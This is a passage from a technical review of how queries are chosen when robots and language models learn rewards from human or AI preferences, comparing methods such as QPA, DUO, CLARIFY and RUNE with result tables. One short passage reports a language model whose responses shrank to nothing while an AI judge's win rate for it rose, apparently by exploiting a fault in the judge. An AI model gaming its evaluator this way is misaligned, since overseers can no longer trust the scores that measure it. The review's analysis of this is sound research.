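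That explanation does not apply to the individual participants in Shin and colleagues' study, yet ensemble disagreement also had no clear benefit with their labels. But the pools in that study were small, and Zhou and Biyik's labels came from a mixed crowd, so neither study is a good test of whether disagreement helps when one consistent person answers queries from a large pool.

### Ensemble size, calibration and running time

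Enlarging the ensemble helped only at sizes that few robotics projects would use. In a separate test with three seeds, Zhou and Biyik increased the ensemble from 5 to 150 members and measured its accuracy after 60 selected queries. The table gives the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the teacher's answer, calculated from the average log probabilities.

| Reward models | Ensemble | Subspace Kalman filter |
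|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The ensemble hardly improved between 5 and 75 members. The jump at 100 could be real, but three seeds are too few to establish it, and the score fell again at 150. Dropout scored below 0.5 at several sizes, so its predictions were worse than giving every answer an even chance.

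Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration on one Walker dataset, again with three seeds. The Kalman filter had the lowest expected calibration error, which measures how far the average predicted probability in each group of similar predictions is from how often those predictions come true. The ensemble with selected queries had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, and the Kalman filter came second.

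Gleave and Irving's ensembles showed that good calibration does not guarantee good queries. This is because both scores measure the models' combined predictions, not the differences between them.

The Kalman filter ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as last-layer sampling. Choosing the queries often took little time. For example, it added only half a minute to a Laplace run of almost six hours, but it added nearly three and a half hours to a last-layer sampling run of nine and a half hours.

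The ensemble needs more computation than the Kalman filter. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to roughly the computation the Kalman filter uses per update, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation all failed to fit the preferences. A robot system that collects answers in batches could save time by retraining its ensemble once per batch, but it would then choose each query in a batch without knowing the answers to the others.

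### From better predictions to policies

Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on all 12 datasets, with five seeds each. The large differences in prediction mostly did not carry over to the policies' returns. Policies from all five active methods reached similar returns, either level with those of policies trained on the true reward or slightly below them.

This weakens the practical case for selection, but the test may be too easy to reveal its benefits, since offline algorithms can solve some standard datasets with almost no reward information. A policy also doesn't need exact preference probabilities. Two reward models that rank a fast gait above a slow one can lead to the same behaviour even if one predicts a 0.7 probability that the teacher will prefer the fast gait and the other predicts 0.95.

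Offline algorithms tend to keep the policy close to the data. A robot that practises with its learned reward can leave the recorded behaviour and reach states where the reward model is badly wrong, so it could be more sensitive to errors in that model. The small differences between Zhou and Biyik's policies therefore do not rule out larger differences in a training loop like PEBBLE's.

### Random queries in language-model training

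Active selection has also been tested with language models, where a judge usually answers a query by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from it in 2022, and two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions using different rules and pools of responses.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The current model writes new responses throughout training, so the pool changes over time, unlike in the robot tests on recorded data. The study used models with up to seven billion parameters and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Other AI models acted as judges.

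Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. From these, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score based on how much training has changed the probability of each response. Unlike disagreement sampling, the rule uses no ensemble, and its second step favours pairs where the model already ranks one response clearly above the other.

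Random selection gave a higher average win rate against the starting model than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, with three seeds in each. When GPT-5 judged a seven-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the win rate was 55% with random pairs and 49% with active ones. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

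Active selection sometimes preserved accuracy on general benchmarks better than random selection, but not reliably. On the harmlessness data with a weak judge, the Gemma-2B model's accuracy fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. The larger drop came from runs in which the model collapsed. On general instructions with the same judge, the Llama-3.2-3B model lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection.

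These collapses also make the win rates hard to interpret, because a higher win rate can mean that the model has exploited a fault in the judge. In one Gemma-2B run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the judge's win rate for the model rose from 50% to more than 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because a pre-trained model already writes sensible responses, so almost any pair provides a useful signal. But when a robot starts with random movements, most of its early clips show nothing worth comparing. The explanation better fits a robot that has first learned from demonstrations, as the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues had. The twentyfold overhead probably does not apply to robots, because a robot's clips are already in its replay buffer and its reward models are small.

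### A positive result with a varied pool

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from active selection. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses, which varied widely in quality. An ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model predicted each response's reward, and the standard deviation of the predictions measured the ensemble's uncertainty. A large language model then judged one pair of responses per prompt.

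The most successful rules aimed to select pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to one response's predicted reward, subtracts a multiple from the other's, and picks the pair with the largest resulting gap. Another rule in the comparison, InfoMax, picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain, and is the closest of the rules to disagreement sampling.

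Suppose one pair of responses has predicted rewards of 2 and −2, each with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another pair has predicted rewards of 0, each with an uncertainty of 1.5. If the uncertainty is multiplied by 1, DeltaUCB picks the first pair because its gap is 2.5 − (−2.5), or 5, while the second pair's gap is 3. In the first pair, the response with the higher predicted reward has between a 95% and 99% chance of winning. InfoMax picks the second pair, where either response's chance of winning could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

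Melikidze and colleagues report that DeltaUCB and a related rule based on random draws from the estimated rewards consistently beat existing uncertainty-based rules and simple baselines, including random pairs. The advantage held for fine-tuned language models and for reward models. Datasets collected with the two rules matched or improved on those from non-adaptive methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

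This result is strong evidence for using an ensemble to choose queries, but not for choosing the most uncertain ones. It also depends on how researchers use the answers. Melikidze and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a base model on each finished dataset, so the new model could still learn from pairs whose answers the ensemble could predict. In PEBBLE, the ensemble that chooses the queries also learns from the answers, so it learns little from pairs whose answers it can already predict.

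Pairs of clips that differ greatly in quality could still be useful in robotics because people can judge them more reliably. A replay buffer contains many such pairs, since it mixes clips from early and late policies. A rule for choosing queries for human teachers might have to give up some of the information in an uncertain query to get a more dependable answer.

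## Why the most uncertain pair can be a poor question

Disagreement sampling aims to pick the queries whose answers would change the reward model most, but those answers may not help the policy. The disagreement score doesn't account for whether the clips show behaviour the policy has abandoned, whether several queries in one session are nearly identical, or whether the teacher can say which clip is better. A more accurate reward model may also make no difference to the policy, and random queries may improve the reward model just as well.

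Of these explanations, researchers have tested the effect of outdated clips most directly, by changing only where the queries come from. They have also tested remedies for repetition and unclear pairs, but usually together with other changes. The idea that selection adds little when the pool is already varied is mostly conjecture.

### Clips of behaviour the policy has abandoned

After a walking robot has learned to stay upright, the replay buffer may still hold clips of it thrashing on the ground. The ensemble may disagree strongly about which way of thrashing is better, because few earlier answers cover thrashing, so disagreement sampling selects pairs of these clips for queries. The answers improve the reward model only for states the robot no longer visits.

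Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and supported their argument with an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error in the predicted reward over the states and actions the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the critic's average error in estimating returns under that predicted reward. The estimated return $\hat Q$ then differs from the true return $Q$, on average over the same states and actions, by at most:

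$$\lVert Q - \hat Q \rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the return. Reward errors in states the policy never visits do not affect this bound. But the bound only covers the robot's current behaviour. Improving the policy also requires evaluating actions it rarely takes, and the bound gives no guarantee for those.

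Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a task where a point moves across a square towards a goal. They ran PEBBLE with eight queries, asked one at a time, each comparing two five-step clips. After a random first query, both uniform sampling and disagreement sampling typically chose clips outside the area where the current policy moved. Drawing clips from recent experience kept the queries inside that area and led to much better performance.

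Misalignment therefore affects uniform sampling too. It explains why both rules waste queries, but it explains their similar results only if disagreement sampling wastes at least as many as uniform sampling. That is plausible, since an ensemble tends to disagree most where it has few answers, but the demonstration is too small to establish it.

The QPA method draws its queries at random from the most recent trajectories (ten trajectories on most tasks). It uses one reward model instead of an ensemble. Half of each batch for training the policy and critic also comes from the recent trajectories, so that the critic learns most where the reward is most accurate. QPA also cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair and gives them the original pair's label.

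The table compares QPA with PEBBLE using disagreement sampling. The scores are averages of five runs with a perfect scripted teacher.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
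| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA's lead on Walker and Quadruped was largest with the smallest budgets. On the three robot-arm tasks Hu and colleagues tested, its lead was only 5 to 7 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was often around 40.

These scores reflect all three changes. In the ablations, recent queries alone improved PEBBLE, and combining them with the new training batches improved it further. The shorter pairs usually helped. Hu and colleagues also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried clips. On three locomotion tasks, this likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher for recent ones. Returns were also higher with recent queries.

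That ablation appears to change both the pool and the selection rule, because QPA selects its recent queries at random while PEBBLE uses disagreement sampling. Hu and colleagues separated the two in another test, which kept QPA's random selection but drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined. Since selection was random in every case, the older clips are the likely cause. This is the most direct evidence that misalignment wastes queries.

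PEBBLE's queries in these experiments were more recent than the phrase "entire buffer" suggests. The published settings give PEBBLE a query buffer of 100, apparently counted in trajectories, like QPA's buffer of 10. On Walker, for example, episodes last 1,000 steps and there is a session every 20,000 steps, so PEBBLE's buffer reaches back five sessions. QPA's covers only the second half of the time since the last session.

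Random choice among recent clips therefore beat disagreement sampling over a longer history. Hu and colleagues did not test disagreement sampling among the recent clips, which might have worked better than either.

The advantage also disappeared on a different set of tasks. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran QPA and PEBBLE on six simulated robot-arm tasks, five times each. After one million steps, both methods averaged a 53% success rate. QPA did much better on Handle Press (80% against 42%) but much worse on Window Close (26% against 60%). On Door Unlock, QPA reached 28%, compared with 80% in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Different query budgets may explain part of that gap.

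Misalignment also cannot explain every disappointing result. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms do not have this problem, because their clips come from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues used such algorithms in 2017 and still got mixed results from disagreement sampling.

### Near-copies in the same session

Selection rules usually score each pair separately. If the ensemble's predictions of whether hopping is better than running are uncertain, nearly all the highest-scoring pairs may compare the two.

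The answer to the earlier pair, with predictions of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, provides 0.48 bits of information. After the teacher has given it, the answer to a second pair with the same three predictions provides only 0.25 bits, even if the teacher judges that pair afresh. If the second pair were an exact copy of the first, a perfect scripted teacher would repeat its answer and provide no new information. Yet the algorithm gives both pairs the full score because it calculates the scores before it receives any answers.

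Drawing queries from recent clips can make repetition worse. Hu and colleagues tested buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. The buffer of 50 gave no improvement on Quadruped running, presumably because the older clips were out of date. The buffer of 5 was not always better than the buffer of 10, and they suggest that pairs from such a small buffer are more likely to resemble each other.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, combined recent behaviour, uncertainty and diversity in one procedure:

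1. DUO scores every stored trajectory by how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions. It samples trajectories in proportion to how far they score above the average and never draws those below it. An old trajectory can qualify if the policy would still act that way.
2. It cuts random segments from these trajectories and pairs them. It discards any pair on which all ensemble members prefer the same clip, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference.
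3. It sorts the top pairs into groups with k-means clustering and asks only about the pair nearest the centre of each group. It sets the number of groups automatically, stopping when another group would make them only slightly tighter.

The pair with predictions of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 has a gap of 0.9 in the second step. A pair with predictions of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 is excluded because all three members give the same clip the higher reward.

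The clustering compares predicted rewards instead of robot states. For each pair of 50-step clips, DUO lists the 50 step-by-step differences between the clips' predicted rewards. A robot lying on its back has quite different joint angles from one lying on its side, so a rule based on states would select both for queries. If the reward model predicts equally low rewards for both positions, DUO treats pairs that differ only in these positions as similar. This may be why DUO's filter helped while the hybrid rules in B-Pref, which compared states, did worse than uncertainty alone. However, two pairs can have the same predicted differences for unrelated reasons, and DUO may then query only one of them.

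Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other extensions of PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. DUO did best on most tasks. It did slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah. On Door Open, all the methods reached a similar success rate, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their entire budget.

Some of this advantage comes from timing. Because the filter removes repeated queries, DUO uses fewer per session and its budget lasts longer. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on Quadruped, those methods all improved, but DUO still outperformed them.

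In the ablations, removing any of the three parts hurt performance, and Feng and colleagues credit all three without singling one out. The result suggests that uncertainty is still useful once the clips are relevant to the policy, so choosing at random among recent clips is probably not the best available rule. But DUO did worse than QPA on Cheetah, so the benefit is not universal. QPA also did slightly better with the scripted teacher that gives wrong answers at random, possibly because mistakes do more harm on uncertain queries.

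Feng and colleagues also ran a test with one person, who already knew the task and answered 150 queries for each method. The goal was for the four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. The ten evaluations measure the reliability of the trained policy, but measuring the reliability of the method would require more training runs and more people.

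Zhou and Biyik's ensemble clearly benefited from query selection on fixed data. It learned from each answer before choosing the next query, so it avoided the near-duplicate queries that can fill a batch. This fits the idea that repetition limits the benefit of selection in large batches, but those tests differed from robot training in many other ways.

### Pairs the teacher cannot rank

A scripted teacher can detect even the smallest difference in reward, but a person cannot. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled 60 pairs at each of several differences in return and found that their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They argue that disagreement sampling makes this worse because it favours pairs with similar returns.

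Their argument starts from a simple model of the ensemble. Each member estimates the return of each clip with an independent random error of standard deviation $c$. If the true returns differ by $\Delta$, the member's estimate of the difference follows a normal distribution:

$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 \sim N(\Delta,\, 2c^2)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this estimate into a predicted preference. The formula is steepest around zero and nearly flat far from it, so the same errors cause more disagreement when the clips have similar returns. With $c = 1$, the variance of the predicted preferences is about 0.068 when the true returns are equal and 0.013 when they differ by 3. Disagreement sampling would therefore select the pair with equal returns.

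The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for clips that look alike. A neural network gives similar inputs similar rewards, so an ensemble member that overestimates one clip will probably overestimate the other too. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.99, the variance for equally good clips falls from 0.068 to about 0.001, well below that of the clearly different pair. When a clip is compared with itself, every member predicts 0.5 and the disagreement is zero. The argument therefore applies better to clips that look different but are about equally good.

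*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A person may easily see that two robots move differently and still have no preference, for example because both gaits are equally poor.

The model also assumes that the errors have the same size for every clip. In practice, an ensemble's predictions usually vary more for unfamiliar clips, so an unfamiliar pair with very different returns could cause more disagreement than a familiar pair with equal returns. Experiments are needed to test whether disagreement sampling picks unclear pairs.

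S-EPOA's measurements cannot settle the question because they lack a random baseline. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, using recorded data. Its scripted teacher skipped any pair of clips whose rewards differed by less than half the average clip's reward. The table gives the share of queries the teacher could answer. The baseline in the middle column has no uncertainty rule and presumably draws its queries at random.

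| Task | Disagreement sampling | Baseline without an uncertainty rule | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammer | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweep Into | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Walker | 16% | 36% | 47% |

Disagreement sampling picked unclear pairs more often on all four tasks. It still gave better policies than the baseline on all nine tasks in the main comparison, at two levels of strictness, while apparently learning from fewer usable answers. This would mean the answers it did get were much more informative. In B-Pref, disagreement sampling similarly beat uniform sampling despite drawing more ties.

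The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the paper's tables conflict. In the main table, the baseline's success rate is 14% on Dial Turn and 23% on Sweep Into. In a separate table on query budgets, it is 57% and 61%, with apparently the same settings. Those figures match the main table's results for disagreement sampling, so one of the tables may be mislabeled.

The strict scripted teacher also seems to exaggerate the problem. When the researchers answered queries on Walker themselves, they could judge 53% of the pairs from disagreement sampling and 63% of those from CLARIFY, compared with 16% and 47% for the scripted teacher. The two methods differed more in the accuracy of the human answers, which matched the true reward 67% of the time with disagreement sampling and 87% with CLARIFY.

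### What wrong answers cost

Information theory gives a limit on how much an unreliable answer can teach. Suppose the learner has no idea which clip is better, so a correct answer would be worth 1 bit. If the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, some of the answer's entropy $H$ is only noise, and the information that remains is:

$$I_{\max} = 1 - H(e)$$

With an error rate of 10%, $H(e)$ is 0.47 bits, so each answer carries at most 0.53 bits. The teacher would need to answer about twice as many queries to provide the same information as a teacher who makes no errors, and far more at higher error rates.

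| Wrong answers | Most information per answer (bits) | Answers needed to match one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 33% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

By this measure, each human answer to a CLARIFY query could carry up to 0.44 bits, more than five times the 0.08 bits for an answer to a disagreement-sampling query. Both figures assume that the errors are random and that the learner starts with no information about the answer.

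A pair whose answer the learner can already guess may be a better choice than the most uncertain pair if the teacher is less likely to err on it. Suppose the learner is 90% sure which clip is better, and the difference is so clear that the teacher errs only 2% of the time. The answer provides 0.38 bits of information about which clip is better. If the learner thinks either clip in another pair is equally likely to be better, but the teacher errs on that pair 30% of the time, the answer provides only 0.12 bits.

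A human answer that disagrees with the scripted reward is not always a mistake. In Hu and colleagues' Cheetah experiments, the script scored only speed, so it ranked a robot that was lying down but still sliding forward above one that was standing still. A person would normally choose the standing robot. When they used human answers instead, the robot ran more naturally.

Errors on close pairs may also do less damage than one would expect from their number, because a policy that chooses the slightly worse of two similar behaviours performs almost as well. Li and colleagues' pole-balancing results support this, but their locomotion results mostly do not.

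Noise does not always favour random queries either. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports simulations of a person and a robot learning together. The reward model needed 958 random queries to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 queries chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by a rule named boundary lookahead. Noisier answers raised all three totals but increased the relative advantage of active selection. This may be because mistakes make every answer less informative, so wasting queries does more harm. Whether this holds for real people probably depends on whether their errors are concentrated on the pairs that the rule selects.

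### Choosing pairs that are easier to judge

Several methods still look for uncertain pairs but try to avoid those the teacher cannot rank. CLARIFY trains a network to represent each clip as a point. Training moves two clips apart if the teacher could choose between them and closer together if the teacher skipped the pair. A second training term keeps preferred clips near each other and rejected clips near each other. CLARIFY then favours pairs at distances where earlier answers were usually clear, and selects the ones on which the reward models disagree most.

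On the seven robot-arm tasks, CLARIFY's average success rate was 58%, compared with 46% for disagreement sampling. With a stricter teacher, the averages were 55% and 40%. Each result comes from six runs. In the human test on Walker, with 100 answers per run and three runs, CLARIFY's average return was 421, compared with 266 for disagreement sampling.

When Mu and colleagues selected pairs solely by how likely they were to be clear, CLARIFY's success rate fell from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. They suspect that these pairs were too similar to each other, which is the same repetition problem.

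S-EPOA instead teaches the robot a range of distinct skills before collecting any preferences. It then scores each pair of clips using two quantities that run from 0 to 1, the difference in estimated return between the skills in the two clips and the ensemble's disagreement. It adds 1 to each quantity and multiplies the results. A pair with maximum disagreement but skills of equal estimated return scores 2 × 1, or 2. A pair halfway up both scales scores 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so S-EPOA chooses it over the first pair.

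To test this, Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that answered at random when the full trajectories behind two clips had similar returns. The share of pairs the teacher could judge rose from 24% to 46% on Walker running but only from 25% to 29% on Quadruped running. Because half of random answers are wrong, the error rate fell from about 38% to 27% on Walker and from about 37% to 36% on Quadruped.

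Yet the ablation on Quadruped running found a benefit from S-EPOA's selection rule, on top of a large benefit from learning skills first. A drop of one percentage point in errors can hardly explain this. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods there with a perfect teacher, when there were no errors to avoid. The varied skills probably helped in other ways, such as giving the robot more useful behaviour to compare. To learn them, S-EPOA's robots trained for 500,000 to one million steps before the first query, while PEBBLE's trained for 9,000.

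Clips in which the robot barely moves can score high on uncertainty even though they reveal little about the task. SENIOR, by Ni and colleagues, therefore selects pairs in which the gripper moves through many positions, and in different directions from one clip to the other. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on the six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%. But the scripted teacher made no mistakes, and SENIOR also gives the policy an exploration bonus, so the result does not show how much a person would benefit from easier comparisons.

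Kadokawa and colleagues attribute unclear pairs to the policy, which changes only a little with each update and so tends to produce similar clips. Their method, DAPPER, trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and compares it with earlier ones. A separate network learns from the teacher's "can't tell" answers which comparisons are likely to be clear, and the new policy gets extra reward for behavior that is easy to distinguish from that of earlier policies.

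This approach still keeps the queries relevant, because one clip in each pair comes from the newest policy. In experiments with legged robots, DAPPER needed fewer queries than earlier methods, and it was the only one that kept learning reliably as the pairs became harder to judge. It saves the teacher's time but takes a lot of computation, because the published settings require training a new policy for about 4.9 million simulated steps for every ten queries.

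Kadokawa and colleagues note that rules based on information gain already avoid some unclear pairs, such as those for which every ensemble member predicts that either option is equally likely to be preferred. But these rules do not avoid a pair that the teacher cannot judge if the members make confident, conflicting predictions about it.

### When a better reward model changes little

Even a query that is relevant, new and easy to answer may not improve the policy, because a better fit doesn't always produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik's selected queries clearly improved their ensemble's predictions on fixed data, but the policies trained afterwards differed little.

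However, some recorded datasets are poor tests of this. CLARIFY avoided D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded robot behaviour, because policies trained on it can do well even with wrong rewards, an effect researchers call a survival instinct.

The most useful reward may not be the most accurate one. In the navigation demonstration, the reward learned from recent clips differed from the true reward but discouraged detours more strongly. When Hu and colleagues gave QPA more queries and continued querying throughout training, its policy often learned faster than one trained on the true reward, and on Quadruped running it reached a higher score. They suggest that the learned reward included some of the later consequences of each action, which would make it easier to learn from. They did not test this explanation separately.

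How much selection can add also depends on the pool. Suppose a share $f$ of the candidate pairs is useful and the rest teach nothing. Random selection spends a share $f$ of the budget on useful pairs. With ten candidates for every query, a perfect selection rule spends all of it on useful pairs if $f$ is at least 10%, and a share $10f$ otherwise. The most it can multiply the number of useful answers by is therefore:

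$$\min\left(10,\ \frac{1}{f}\right)$$

If 5% of the pairs are useful, selecting pairs can yield up to ten times as many useful answers. If 80% are useful, it can yield at most 25% more, and an imperfect rule could easily lose that advantage by picking repetitive or unclear pairs.

The experiments of Wilson and colleagues fit this pattern. Selecting queries helped greatly on Mountain Car, where many random pairs were hard to tell apart, and little on Acrobot, where a few random queries were enough. But the two tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Oh and colleagues raise the same question for language models, asking when selection can improve on random choice from a pool that is already rich and comes from the current model. Their results do not establish that random selection did well because the pool was rich.

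Query selection can also lose its advantage over random choice because the selection rule performs worse. In the *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* simulations, choosing queries by information gain took fewer queries than choosing them at random when the reward depended on only a few outcomes. This advantage disappeared as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested, information gain took more queries. Many early robotics studies used only a few reward features, so their gains may not carry over to more complex preferences.

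To test the varied-pool explanation directly, an experiment could compare uniform and disagreement sampling, using the same learner and budget, with and without PEBBLE's exploratory opening phase. If the explanation is right, disagreement sampling should have a larger advantage without that phase, provided the buffer still contains some useful pairs. If it contains none, both methods will fail until the robot produces new behaviour to compare.

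## Paying the policy to visit states with uncertain reward

If a robot arm has never touched a door handle, no selection rule can find a clip of it doing so. An exploration bonus uses the ensemble's disagreement earlier, while the robot is acting, and gives the policy extra reward for visiting states whose reward is uncertain.

Liang and colleagues built RUNE on this idea. In their own tests, it outperformed PEBBLE and three alternative exploration bonuses. Later papers that use it as a baseline report results ranging from a clear gain over PEBBLE to a clear loss.

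### How RUNE calculates the reward

RUNE's reward is the mean prediction of PEBBLE's three reward models plus their standard deviation times a weight β, which decays exponentially during training:

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1 - \rho)^t$$

Liang and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 0.05 and tried decay rates ρ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps.

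Suppose an arm can either push a door or pull it. All three models predict a reward of 0.30 for pushing. For pulling they predict 0.79, 0.29 and −0.21, which gives a slightly lower mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.41. With the middle decay rate, the total rewards are:

| Training step | Weight β | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
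| 50,000 | 0.0003 | 0.300 | 0.290 |

Pulling gets more reward at first because of the bonus. After about 7,100 steps, pushing gets more, even if the models still disagree about pulling as much as they did at the start. Answers that reduce this disagreement make the bonus disappear sooner.

The models' outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions cannot exceed 0.94 and the bonus cannot exceed 0.047 per step. A single bonus this small can change the policy's choice only between actions of nearly equal value, but bonuses accumulate over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step adds as much as 2 to the return.

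RUNE takes little extra computation. When PEBBLE relabels the buffer after a feedback session, RUNE stores the standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted rewards for each step alongside the mean. Exploration bonuses based on predicting the robot's movements need additional networks.

### Tests on robot arms

Liang and colleagues ran PEBBLE with and without the bonus on six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They also added the bonus to PrefPPO, the older on-policy method, on a seventh task, Button Press. A scripted teacher gave perfect answers, and each result averages five runs. The PEBBLE settings specify disagreement sampling, so the bonus was the main difference between the two versions.

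| Task | Queries | Success without the bonus | Success with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
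| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other two. On all seven tasks, RUNE did at least as well with half the queries as the unmodified method did with the full budget.

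The individual gains are less certain than this pattern. Five runs average 0.8 ± 0.4 when four always succeed and one always fails, so the rise from 0.8 to 1.0 on Sweep Into could be due to a single run. On Door Unlock with 5,000 queries, the two ranges overlap almost completely, and the gain of 0.14 is about half its standard error.

Tuning may also explain some of the gain. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates and report the best results, while plain PEBBLE has no decay rate to tune. If the three settings were equally good and each averaged five runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best of the three would still beat their true average by about 0.15 by chance, which is as large as the gain on Door Unlock. Tuning also favors their method in every comparison, so the consistent gains across tasks are somewhat weaker evidence that the method helps.

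Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that ignore the reward models:

- State entropy pays for distance from the states already in the buffer, as in PEBBLE's opening phase.
- Dynamics disagreement trains five networks to predict the next state and pays for the variance of their predictions.
- Prediction error trains one such network and pays for the size of its mistakes.

All three generally helped PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE learned faster than any of them on the tasks tested. Every method had the same starting weight of 0.05 and the same set of decay rates to choose from. But a distance between robot states and a standard deviation of rewards have different units, so the same weight can produce bonuses of very different sizes. Unless the code rescales the bonuses, some of RUNE's lead could come from the weight suiting its bonus better.

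Some further tests support the proposed mechanism. On Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, by a measure that ignores differences with no effect on which policies are best. On Window Close, cutting the queries per session from 50 to 10 greatly reduced PEBBLE's final success rate but not RUNE's. Ensembles of three, five and seven models performed about equally well.

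### RUNE as a baseline in later papers

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) found almost no benefit from RUNE when the teacher answered perfectly. The paper's own method estimates which steps in a clip matter most to the teacher's choice. Over five runs per task, RUNE's normalised score averaged 0.53 on six robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE. On three locomotion tasks, RUNE averaged 0.49 and PEBBLE 0.48.

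RUNE did better in the SENIOR experiments of Ni and colleagues, who added its bonus to both PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN). MRN also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic trained on it predicts the teacher's answers. The table gives success rates after one million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE | MRN | MRN with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
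| Door Lock | 82% | 54% | 60% | 76% |
| Window Close | 60% | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Handle Press | 42% | 58% | 62% | 76% |
| Window Open | 20% | 60% | 44% | 78% |
| Door Open | 60% | 60% | 38% | 42% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 48% | 52% | 66% |
| Average | 53% | 60% | 54% | 70% |

The MRN comparison is the better test of the bonus. According to the published settings, PEBBLE chose queries by entropy while RUNE and MRN used disagreement, so the first two columns also differ in query selection. Adding the bonus to MRN helped on all six tasks, by 16 percentage points on average.

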